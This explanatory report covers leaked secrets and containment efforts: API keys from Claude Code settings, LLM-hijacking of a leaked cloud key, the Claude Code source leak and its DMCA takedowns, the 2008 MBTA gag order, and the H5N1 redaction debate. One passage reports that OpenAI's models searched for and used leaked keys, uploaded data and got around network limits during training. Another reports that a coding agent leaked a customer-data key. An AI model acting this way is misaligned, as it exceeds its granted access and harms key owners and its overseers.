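Two counts of these files suggest that developers had taken down most of the secrets by November 2026, after anyone watching GitHub could have collected them. The security company Apiiro searched GitHub in the first days of that month and found 1,379 different secrets in the settings files, or 2,539 when it included older versions and some related files, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. GitGuardian instead counted everything uploaded between January 2025 and 7 November 2026 and found 31,088 secrets, of which 5,343 worked when it detected them. The companies' different methods may explain part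 of the gap.

Automatic scanners can warn developers before this happens, though they miss many secrets. Apiiro tried two popular ones on the 1,122 settings files that contained secrets. One flagged 564 files and the other 643, and both missed 215. Many of the passwords were ordinary words inside a command, without a format that a scanner could recognise.

### How quickly people use a leaked key

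In June 2024 the security company Permiso put a working Amazon cloud key on GitHub as a test. The account behind it gave access to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and Permiso recorded every request. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that strangers began trying the key within minutes. Heavy use started about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days.

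Most of the prompts were sexual roleplay, and a small share involved child abuse. The attacker was apparently selling a chat service and running it at Permiso's expense. KrebsOnSecurity's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots* (2024) says the chat service was using the key within minutes, which seems to conflate the first attempts with the later traffic.

Amazon noticed the key on the day Permiso posted it and sent a warning, so an ordinary customer could have cancelled it long before the heavy use began. Permiso left it active on purpose, and Amazon objected that the test deliberately ignored good security practice. Amazon also restricted the key on 1 August. But if heavy use began about 40 days after the upload, it started around 4 August, so the restriction evidently did not stop the attacker from using the AI models. An automatic restriction by the provider reduces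 the risk, but the owner still has to cancel the key.

This was one key on one service, so the exact times may not apply elsewhere. Still, if strangers can find a key within minutes, an owner who deletes it after an hour should assume somebody has it.

### How many leak, and how many still work

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub projects in 2025, up 34% from the year before. The figure for 2021 was about 11 million. The 2025 count excludes secrets added in earlier years.

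GitGuardian connects the increase with the spread of AI programming tools. It found secrets in 3.2% of the changes made with Claude Code, compared with a general rate of 1.5%, according to a summary on daily.dev. This does not show that the tool caused the difference, since people who use it may also be less experienced or may work on projects that need more keys. The total also grew partly because people published more code. The number of public changes rose by 43% in 2025, GitGuardian (2026) reported, which is more than the rise in secrets. The number of secrets per change therefore fell slightly:

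1.34 / 1.43 ≈ 0.94,

or about 6% fewer. Attackers benefit from the total, however, and that is still rising.

In 2026, owners had still not revoked 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022, according to the same summary of GitGuardian's report. Some of these secrets may belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing. Other owners may not know about the leak, or may fear breaking a program that depends on the secret.

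Some working keys have ended up in the data that companies use to train AI models. In February 2025 Truffle Security reported about 12,000 working keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that developers have used to train models such as DeepSeek's. SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data* adds that 63% of them appeared on more than one page. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Its owner could hardly have removed it from all those pages, or from every downloaded copy of the collection, but could have cancelled it once so that no copy worked. Removing knowledge from a trained model is difficult, but a cancelled key would be useless even if a model had memorised it.

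AI models have also begun looking for leaked keys. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published six accounts of its models misbehaving, including by using leaked keys, uploading data publicly and getting around network limits. An old key that criminals would ignore could still be used if a model given an unrelated task searches for any key that helps.

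### Secrets inside AI prompts

A secret sent to an AI service can also leak without appearing on any public page. HD Moore of the security company Dragos tested this between July and November 2026. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the researchers put traceable secrets into about two million prompts. The secrets included unique web addresses and fake Amazon keys that opened only empty test accounts. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, each secret went to one provider in a single request, so if anyone later used it, Moore knew which request it had come from.

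The fake keys led to signs of break-ins at at least three companies that run AI models for others. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that in the most serious case attackers took a couple of hundred of the keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of requests with them. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. A few hundred keys from two million prompts is a small share, but it is a minimum, because Moore could not detect a thief who read a prompt and did not use the key.

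The test also cast doubt on privacy settings. Systems belonging to a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked as not to be collected or stored, the share was about two thirds. An opened address is weaker evidence than a used key, because an AI service might open links automatically to answer the prompt. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an address that somebody in China opened 24 days after Moore sent it, and that several other devices opened afterwards, which automatic opening would hardly explain. The study did not show that all AI services leak prompts.

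OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many such providers, responded within days. It said in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. It also withdrew its zero-retention label, a promise not to store prompts, from 125 of the model services it listed, in some cases as a precaution. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed providers as Together AI, Phala and Novita. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter itself had not named them by 1 December but had linked to statements from all three.

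The statements describe different failures. Phala said an attacker had broken into a server in October. Novita said a configuration error had sent some customers' requests to another company for more than five months. Together AI's case began much like Microsoft's, with a key on GitHub. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI programming agents put the key in a public project. The key gave access to a private store of customers' prompts, which an outsider downloaded before Together AI undid the change. The downloaded prompts contained five of Moore's fake keys.

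The providers advised customers to replace any secret they might have included in a prompt. Customers could do this without knowing who had the copies, but they had to know about the leak. Some affected providers had not publicly announced a leak, so some customers had to rely on OpenRouter's notice. Customers could not replace other information they had typed, such as business plans or medical details.

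## Takedown notices and court orders: Claude Code, 2026, and the Boston subway talk, 2008

Owners who cannot revoke leaked material sometimes take legal action. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. The company sent GitHub a copyright notice meant to remove 97 projects, but GitHub briefly disabled about 8,100. In August 2008 Boston's transit agency obtained a court order that stopped three students from describing flaws in its fare cards for ten days.

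### A debugging file in a public package

Claude Code runs on a programmer's own computer and sends requests to Anthropic's AI models. Anthropic distributes it through npm, a public registry where developers download and update software. Users receive a minified version, which works like the original but is much harder to read because a tool has shortened the names and removed the programmers' comments. To trace errors, developers use a source map, a file that links each piece of minified code to the original line.

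On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with the source map still in the package. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the map pointed to a ZIP archive of the complete original code in Anthropic's own cloud storage, where anyone could download it. The map should have been left out of the package, and the archive should have been private. Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, creates source maps unless developers switch them off. Adding one line to a list of excluded files would have kept the map out of the package.

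Futurism's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the release process had a few manual steps and the team had done one incorrectly. A similar leak had exposed an early version in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*. Cherny wanted more automation instead of more procedure, with Claude checking the results. Automation makes sense for this kind of mistake because a program can compare a package's contents with an approved list before every release.

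The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it in a post on X that drew millions of views. Within hours people had put the full code on GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the affected versions from npm, but too late to contain the code. A private warning even a few hours before the post might have prevented the spread, since Anthropic controlled both the package and the archive and could have removed them before most readers arrived.

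### What the code revealed

The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. This was Claude Code's harness, the software around an AI model that gives it instructions, connects it to other programs and limits what it may do. The code included roughly 40 tools, each with its own permission check, and the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. It also included features that Anthropic had built but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. One part was designed to stop Claude Code from mentioning internal codenames when it contributed to public projects.

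The archive did not include the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. It also contained no training data, customer data or credentials, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak*. Much of the damage was therefore commercial. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) called the leak a free engineering education for competitors, who also learned what Anthropic planned to sell next.

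How much the code helped attackers is less clear. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that it gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse. Someone who knows where a program checks for malicious instructions can concentrate on getting around that check. But a commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that the same code had always been public in minified form, so anyone who really wanted it already had it. The minified code revealed the program's behaviour, but it lacked the comments and names, which show what the programmers had assumed. Compiled Windows patches differ from readable Linux ones in much the same way.

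Some evidence suggests that the comments mattered. Within days of the leak, the security company Adversa AI reported a serious flaw in Claude Code's permission rules. Its report quoted a programmer's comment explaining an assumption that turned out to be wrong. The minified version would not normally contain that comment, so Adversa had probably worked from the leaked source. However, the flaw was already in the product, and a patient attacker might have found it without the leak.

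Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) describes a letter about the leak in which Congressman Josh Gottheimer worried about Chinese companies copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation is a real concern, but it requires access to the model and could go on without the leaked code.

### How a takedown notice works

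Anthropic's main legal tool was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. It protects a site from liability for what its users upload if the site removes material when a copyright owner complains in the proper form. Without this protection, damages would be ruinous for a site that stores millions of users' files, because a single copyright infringement can cost up to $150,000.

GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* requires the copyright owner to send a notice, under penalty of perjury, that identifies the original work and the copies. If the notice covers an entire project, GitHub disables the project promptly. If it covers only some files, the user first gets about one business day to remove them. A user who thinks the notice is mistaken can send a counter notice. GitHub then restores the project unless the owner shows within 10 to 14 days that it has filed a lawsuit. GitHub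 checks that each notice meets the legal requirements but leaves the merits to the parties and their lawyers.

This makes takedowns fast, but the procedure covers only copyright complaints, regardless of how dangerous the material is. Sangfor presumably owned the copyright in its PrintNightmare exploit and could have sent notices against the copies. Microsoft could not have sent them, even though its customers were in danger, because it had not written the code.

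GitHub does not automatically disable forks along with the original project, because their owners may have changed them or may have a right to use the code. The copyright owner has to check the forks and list each one. The exception is a network of more than 100 connected projects, which GitHub may disable as a whole if the copyright owner states that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most of them infringe. Anthropic had used this exception before. GitHub (2025) notes in its public archive of notices that one complaint from the company in March 2025 led to the removal of 438 projects.

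### From 8,100 projects to 97

The 2026 notice targeted a project that contained the leaked code, along with 96 of that project's forks. According to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of reporting by Ars Technica, GitHub acted on a claim that many other forks also infringed and disabled about 8,100 projects. Many of these were legitimate forks of a project that Anthropic had made public, and developers who had never shared leaked code complained on social media.

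Within hours Anthropic asked GitHub to limit the removal to the listed addresses, and GitHub restored the other projects. Cherny said the wider removal was not intentional, and a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, attributed it to "a communication mistake". Only 97 of the 8,100 projects, or about 1.2%, stayed on the list. Some of the rest may have held leaked code that Anthropic had not found. Still, anyone who opened ten of them at random would very probably have found forks with nothing wrong, and GitHub's exception relies on that check.

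The figure of 8,100 in Jenkins (2026), *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, must be the number of projects, not notices. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub processed only 2,661 notices in the whole of 2025, which affected 47,228 projects. Anthropic's mistake disabled about a sixth as many projects as those notices affected.

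The developers had few remedies of their own. If Anthropic had not backed down, each would have had to send a counter notice, wait up to two weeks and risk a lawsuit. Few people do this. TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* reports that users contested or owners retracted only 41 of more than 2,000 notices in 2024. Most notices may well be correct, but the number would also be low if people with a good defence preferred not to provoke a large company. The law also offers little compensation for an honest error. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* warns of damages for anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes, and nothing suggests that Anthropic did this.

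### Mirrors and rewrites

The corrected notice covered 97 projects, but many more people had the code. Zscaler, a security company, found the code still available in hundreds of public projects after Anthropic had sent notices. GitHub also could not remove copies hosted elsewhere. Corsummit, relaying a report by Decrypt, describes a copy with the message "Will never be taken down" on a decentralised service, which has no single host to receive a complaint. Software that disappears from GitHub can also remain available through other download services, as *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found for malicious packages written in the Go language.

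Rewriting the program was another way around the notices. Overnight, the student Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to recreate the core of Claude Code in Python, and published the result as Claw Code. It became one of the most popular projects in GitHub's history, with more than 100,000 users bookmarking it with stars. A later copy, UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, is 96% written in another programming language, Rust.

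Copyright protects how a program is written but generally not the ideas behind it or what it does. Companies that wanted to imitate a rival's software therefore used a clean room. One team studied the original and described its functions, and a second team, which had never seen the original, wrote new code from the description. Corsummit says Claw Code escapes the DMCA entirely because it is this kind of rewrite. Jenkins is much less sure. An AI system that reads the original and produces the new version does not separate the two jobs, and the result could count as an adaptation, which normally needs the owner's permission, though no court has decided the point.

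Anthropic might also have had trouble proving its own rights. Claude Code had reportedly written about 90% of its own code, and the US Copyright Office refuses protection where a machine determined the creative elements of a work. Programmers who direct an AI tool closely may still qualify as authors. But if Anthropic had sued over Claw Code, the defendant could have asked how closely the company's programmers had directed the tool, and if Anthropic had lost, it could have lost its claim to the original code as well. At the end of April, Claw Code was still online.

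Clean-room rewrites used to be slow and expensive, which gave the owner of a leaked program some protection even from people who stayed within the law. Jin's first version took a few hours. If courts accept such rewrites, a takedown notice will protect a leaked program's exact text for as long as hosts cooperate, but hardly anything a competitor would want to learn from it.

Meta faced a different problem in 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, a language model it had shared with selected researchers, leaked online. Anyone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without Meta, so Meta could not shut those users out or correct faults in their copies. Claude Code, by contrast, does nothing useful without a model, and Anthropic can cancel the access of people who connect it to Claude. Nobody can recreate a model's weights overnight from a description of what they do, so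 every copy of LLaMA had to come from the leaked files, which a host could recognise. A takedown notice could therefore target leaked weights more precisely than leaked code, but it would achieve less because each surviving copy is a complete working model.

### Ten days of silence in Boston

Anthropic was trying to remove existing copies, whereas the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs public transport in Boston, tried to act before publication. Zack Anderson, R.J. Ryan and Alessandro Chiesa, undergraduates at MIT, had found flaws in the MBTA's fare cards and planned to present them at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. According to the Sun Journal, they advertised the talk with the question "Want free subway rides for life?" and said they would show others how to repeat what they had done.

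The MBTA sued the students and MIT. On Saturday 9 August 2008, shortly before the students were due to speak, a federal judge issued an order against them, according to RCFP's *Judge lifts gag order on MIT students*. The order barred them for ten days from disclosing anything that could help others ride free. They did not give the talk.

By then the conference had apparently handed out the slides on CD. CRN's *Judge Lifts Gag Order, Allows Freedom Of Speech For MIT Students* describes the MBTA's complaint as being about delivering information to attendees, which is consistent with the slides having been handed out but could also refer to the planned talk. If attendees did have the slides, the order withheld only the spoken explanation and any demonstration, from the audience most able to do without them. The following Thursday, after the conference had ended, Judge George O'Toole kept the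 order in force until the next hearing, as FIRE, a civil liberties group, reported at the time.

At that hearing, on 19 August, the MBTA asked for five more months. The agency admitted in court filings that the fare system had flaws and that repairs would take about that long, according to BetaNews' *Gag order against 'subway hackers' lifted* (2008). The request made sense as an embargo, since the students would have been restrained until a repair was ready. But in making it, the agency told the public that the students were right and that the flaws would remain until about January 2009. This admission was harder to doubt than the claims of three students at a hackers' conference would have been.

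### Why the judge lifted the order

O'Toole refused the five-month order the MBTA wanted and lifted the existing one, which was about to expire. The MBTA had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against attacks on computers. It argued that the students would break this law by giving conference attendees information they could use to cheat the fare system. O'Toole thought a talk was unlikely to count as such an attack. A party that asks a court to restrain someone before trial normally has to show that it will probably win, and the MBTA had not done so.

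The students' lawyers, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also argued that the order violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. An order that forbids speech in advance, known as a prior restraint, is especially hard to justify under American law because it silences people before any court has found they did anything wrong. Marcia Hofmann of the EFF called the presentation protected speech and said that silencing researchers does not improve security, because the flaw existed before the students found it and would remain whether or not they discussed it.

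That last argument goes too far. A flaw exists whether or not anyone talks about it, but publication can greatly increase the number of people able to exploit it, as the rush of attempts after PHP2Shell's release showed. Silence can improve security if the owner uses the time to make repairs, and the MBTA at least had an estimate of how long they would take. The constitutional argument does not depend on Hofmann's claim about security, because speech can deserve protection even when it does harm. But O'Toole never ruled on it. FIRE's *Judge Lifts Gag Order on MIT ‘Subway Hackers’*, relaying a CNET report, says he saw no need to because the computer fraud claim was weak. The students won because the agency had chosen an unsuitable law. A better legal theory might have forced the court to decide how far the First Amendment protects a talk that teaches people to evade fares.

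An English court was more willing to impose a long delay. In 2013 it blocked publication of a paper on weaknesses in the electronic keys of Volkswagen and other cars, and the paper appeared two years later. Because the order came before publication, it could keep the details from most readers, which the Boston order probably could not. It is unclear whether the delay made cars safer. A manufacturer can use two years to change the keys of new models, but a car already on the road stays vulnerable until someone replaces the affected parts. The order did not bind thieves who had worked out the weakness themselves, and drivers had less reason to ask for a repair or buy another lock.

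### Was it worth going to law?

Legal action can slow casual access, and the notice against the Claude Code copies probably did so for a while. Someone who followed an old link to one of the 97 projects would have found it disabled. Many people searched for another copy, and some of those copies were unsafe. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes a project called "Leaked Claude Code" whose download installed information-stealing malware. The link appeared near the top of Google's results until someone removed it. The criminals would probably have exploited interest in the leak without any takedowns. But removing well-known copies can send people to less familiar ones, so Anthropic had a reason to warn developers about fakes as well as to pursue real copies.

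The notices may have been more useful as a statement of rights. According to its own description, Jin's project now centres on the Python source instead of the leaked files, and the later copy carries a disclaimer of any ownership of Anthropic's original. Jin had apparently written the new version because developers expected Anthropic to enforce its copyright. So the threat of legal action pushed the most popular project away from the exact leaked text, but it also helped produce a replacement that more people used and that Anthropic could not easily remove.

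Delaying the spread of material is of little use unless someone can act in the meantime. Anthropic could fix the permission flaw that Adversa reported, but it could not make competitors forget its product plans, however long it had. The MBTA's whole aim was to gain time for a repair that needed about 150 days, and it got ten. Even the full five months would not have restored secrecy if conference attendees had the slides.

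Critics often say that takedowns and lawsuits draw attention to what the owner wants to hide. This seems to have mattered little in Anthropic's case, because Shou's post had already reached millions of people. It probably mattered much more for the MBTA. A talk at a specialist conference became national news, and the coverage continued after the conference ended.

The harm to bystanders is the clearest objection to the Claude Code notice, even though it lasted only hours. Careful drafting can avoid most of this harm, and GitHub has also put money into defending developers. In 2020, the recording industry used the DMCA against youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, claiming that it bypassed copy protection. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that GitHub restored the program and set up a $1 million fund for developers who face excessive claims of this type. GitHub now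 has technical and legal experts examine such claims before it removes anything, but an ordinary copyright notice like Anthropic's gets no such review.

Lawsuits against researchers can do more lasting damage. The students met MBTA officials and voluntarily gave the agency a confidential 30-page analysis of the flaws, yet the lawsuit continued after the judge lifted the order. A student who found the next flaw in a fare card would have had good reason to publish anonymously or tell nobody. The MBTA's alarm was understandable, given how the students had advertised the talk. But the agency needed their cooperation, because they knew how the attack worked and could have left out the most useful details and described the problem only in general terms. After the hearing, the EFF offered to work with the MBTA and said the agency would do better to spend its effort on the fare system than on the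 lawsuit.

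## The bird flu papers, 2011–2012: redaction after review

In December 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to cut the methods from papers they had not yet published. The papers described how two laboratories had made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets through the air. Unlike the court that silenced the Boston students, the government had no power to enforce its request. Both journals still waited while officials looked for a way to let approved scientists read the withheld details. The officials didn't find one, and four months later the government supported full publication.

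### Two routes to the same result

H5N1 began infecting people in China in 1997. People usually catch it from poultry and hardly ever from one another, but more than half of confirmed patients have died. Nobody knew whether the virus could adapt to spread easily among mammals, so the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two groups to find out, one led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Working separately and using different methods, both groups produced viruses that spread between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because flu in ferrets resembles flu in humans in some respects.

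Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Nobody knew how either group's virus would behave in people. The results suggested that a similar virus could arise naturally, but did not show how likely that was. The research was dual-use because details that might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain might also help someone make one.

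### Who already knew

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him describing a "stupid" experiment and "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". An anonymous online timeline, *H5N1*, lists articles about the work published that month in Scientific American and New Scientist.

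Fouchier submitted his paper to Science and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature, so the editors and peer reviewers of both journals learned the methods. The papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the editors asked for the board's opinion, but Epstein (2025) attributes the request to government officials in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The editors and the officials may both have asked. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIH had paid for the experiments but did not know the results were dual-use until Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their manuscripts.

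By December, staff at two laboratories, the editors and reviewers of two journals, government officials and about twenty board members knew the methods. The conference audience and readers of the press reports knew at least that the experiment had worked. That alone was useful to a flu specialist, much as Calif's video was later useful to attackers because it showed that PHP2Shell was worth their time.

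### A redacted paper and a list of readers

The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and the specific mutations. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and their safety measures. The government agreed and promised a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need. Giving different readers different amounts of detail is called tiered access.

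The health department, which includes NIH, had tried once before to discourage a journal from publishing and failed, but this time the editors cooperated. On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also agreed to stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

The government then had to decide who could read the redacted details. Scientists watching for dangerous strains in countries where H5N1 was circulating had the best claim, but they worked in many laboratories under many governments, and new ones would keep joining the field. Somebody would have to set the criteria, check each applicant, send the material securely and deal with anyone who passed it on. Approved readers who built on the restricted methods would also want to publish, and their papers could reveal what the original papers had left out.

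An American agency was an awkward choice for this job because much of the research depended on virus samples from other countries. In 2011 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had adopted a framework under which countries share samples and receive a share of the benefits. The Congressional Research Service warned that some countries might see restricted results as a breach of this agreement and stop sending samples. That could have made it harder to get the viruses most important for surveillance.

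US export law exempts fundamental research, meaning work that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, from its controls on sensitive technology. But the work loses this exemption if the government makes a security review before publication a condition of funding. The university may then need a licence to send the results abroad, or even to show them to a foreign colleague in the same building, which the law also counts as an export. The 2011 reviews were voluntary, so this was more of a problem for the prospects of a permanent system than for the two papers.

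The health department abandoned restricted access for these papers as infeasible. In *One Study, Two Paths*, the board member Ken Berns says there was no good international way to get the details to those who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens. Years later, researchers set up a working system of approved readers for a study of AI protein design, but in early 2012 such a system would have had to be built while two finished papers waited.

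### The Geneva meeting

On 16 and 17 February 2012 the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the papers. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and heard from the researchers. Their report, which appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers, given how urgently health officials needed the information. Some participants added that redaction would not hide much, because the methods were already common in biomedical research and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

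They preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. Fouchier told reporters that the consensus was for publishing the full papers "in the interest of public health", according to *Go-ahead for bird flu study publication after security check* (2012).

The 22 participants included Fouchier, Kawaoka, representatives of the institute that had funded them both, and a member of the NSABB (CIDRAP News, *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, 2012). A group with so many flu specialists was likely to value flu research highly. The WHO had also told participants to look for practical solutions and leave the broader social questions for another meeting. Their conclusion is therefore good evidence that redaction would have been hard to carry out, but weaker evidence that publication was wise.

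### What the details were worth

Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories that knew the important mutations could look for them in samples from birds and people, and might recognise a pandemic strain early. The details could also help officials choose vaccine strains and decide how much vaccine to stockpile. All the mutations Fouchier's group had identified had already appeared separately in natural viruses, so the chance of them combining did not seem remote.

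The board members who explained the December recommendation in Science accepted that the world needed the warning, but thought it could be given without publishing the method. They feared that some person, organisation or government would use the papers to build a virus that killed more people than the 1918 flu. They invoked a duty "to do no harm" and thought the benefits of publishing the method could not outweigh the possible catastrophe.

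The scale of a potential catastrophe depends partly on how deadly H5N1 is. By January 2012 laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, of which 340 (about 59%) were fatal. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes a dispute over this figure. The virologist Peter Palese objected that it counted only people ill enough to go to hospital. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, and a colleague replied that blood surveys supported a rate between 30% and 80%.

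The board's argument does not need the higher figure. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there were twenty infections for every confirmed case, which would bring the death rate down to about 3%. If a virus that deadly infected a third of the world's 7 billion people, it would kill

7 billion × 1/3 × 0.03 = 70 million.

The board could not say how likely such an outcome was, or how much publication would add to the risk. The Congressional Research Service observed that experts mostly disagreed about these probabilities and had no accepted way to determine them. The laboratory viruses might also have been much milder in people than natural H5N1.

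The benefits were also uncertain. Critics pointed out that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a new strain in time, and that laboratories looking for a short list of mutations might miss others just as dangerous. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for the traits that mutations produce than for particular mutations. His approach would still require research on which traits matter, but it makes publishing the list seem less urgent than the Geneva participants suggested.

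### The board reverses itself

The Scientist's *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered* reports that on 29 February Anthony Fauci, head of the NIH institute that had funded both groups, said the government would ask the board to think again. The board met on 29 and 30 March. It read revised manuscripts, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

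The majority held that scientists should communicate freely unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm in the near term, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. They decided that neither exception applied to either paper, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. They added that Fouchier should not include any further information that would make such a virus possible. They also worried that other countries would think the United States was withholding information that could protect their people.

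The six dissenters came to the opposite conclusion about Fouchier's paper. They believed that his viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain. They thought the paper would enable misuse in the near term, and that any help to surveillance would come too slowly to justify the risk. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had used less virulent strains.

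It is hard to say how much the facts had changed. CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported that the revised paper made clear that Fouchier's airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, which differed sharply from his remarks the previous autumn. In Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka said the board now understood the public health value better. But the dissenters had read the same revisions and heard the same briefing. The Scientist's *Flu Review Criticized* reported that Osterholm, who had voted to publish only one of the papers, complained to NIH about the review process in a letter of 12 April.

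Berns's explanation suggests that the board's options had also changed. In December the board could recommend redaction because it expected the government to get the details to those who needed them. By March it no longer expected this, so in practice it had to choose between publishing the methods and withholding them even from people who might use them to prevent a pandemic. A member could reasonably have supported redaction in December and publication in March without thinking the research had become any safer.

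Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* that the health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice on 20 April. Nature put Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, 134 days after the government announced its request for cuts, and Science published Fouchier's later.

### Readers who cannot unlearn

Reviewers can promise not to talk about a paper, and most keep the promise, but they can't unlearn what they read. A virologist who has seen that an approach works will find it hard to ignore when planning the next experiment, and may not notice the influence. Information can also leak through hints and gossip, as the rumours about a withheld method in cryptography showed in 2026.

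Each review of who should see the bird flu methods exposed them to more people. The board had to read the manuscripts to judge whether others should, and the WHO then gave the full texts to its meeting participants so that they could judge the board's redactions. These were responsible readers in controlled settings, so the added danger was probably small. But by the time anyone proposed limiting the methods to a list of approved readers, an informal group had already read them, and that could not be undone.

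Full recall was never possible, but the journals could still have kept the methods from the general public, which Sangfor could no longer do once others had copied its exploit. A redacted paper might have stopped people who could follow instructions but not design the experiment, though even they would have needed considerable laboratory skill. It would have done little to stop experts, since two groups had already reached the result independently. The editors of Nature later decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future, whereas the editors of Science supported an international system for giving such details to readers who need to know them.

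The board thought scrutiny should begin long before a manuscript exists. Early review can be manageable. Under new rules in 2012, NIH checked 785 projects involving the most dangerous pathogens and toxins and classed only ten as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu. But early review cannot anticipate every result. In 2001 researchers working on pest control unexpectedly altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, in a way that defeated vaccination in mice. Their original proposal would have given reviewers little reason to plan for secrecy.

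US policy has since moved further towards controlling funding. The government introduced reviews of dual-use research in 2012, paused funding for some experiments on flu and coronaviruses in 2014, and issued broader rules in 2017 and 2024. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the earlier rules and bans federal funding for experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous and could seriously harm society. An independent panel must review borderline proposals. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and some infectious disease experts feared that it would weaken preparation for future outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy mostly offers advice on publication, suggesting that journals consider stricter review for manuscripts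 on borderline research, and does not create a system of approved readers.

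## AI protein design, 2023–2025: fixing DNA screening before publication

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that freely available AI tools could rewrite a known toxin so that the safety checks at DNA manufacturers no longer recognised it. They warned manufacturers and US officials privately, worked with them on a fix, and published the study in Science almost two years later. They left the most sensitive data out of the paper and gave it to a non-profit, which decides who may see it. US officials had wanted a similar arrangement for the bird flu papers in 2012 but could not set one up.

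### How DNA companies screen orders

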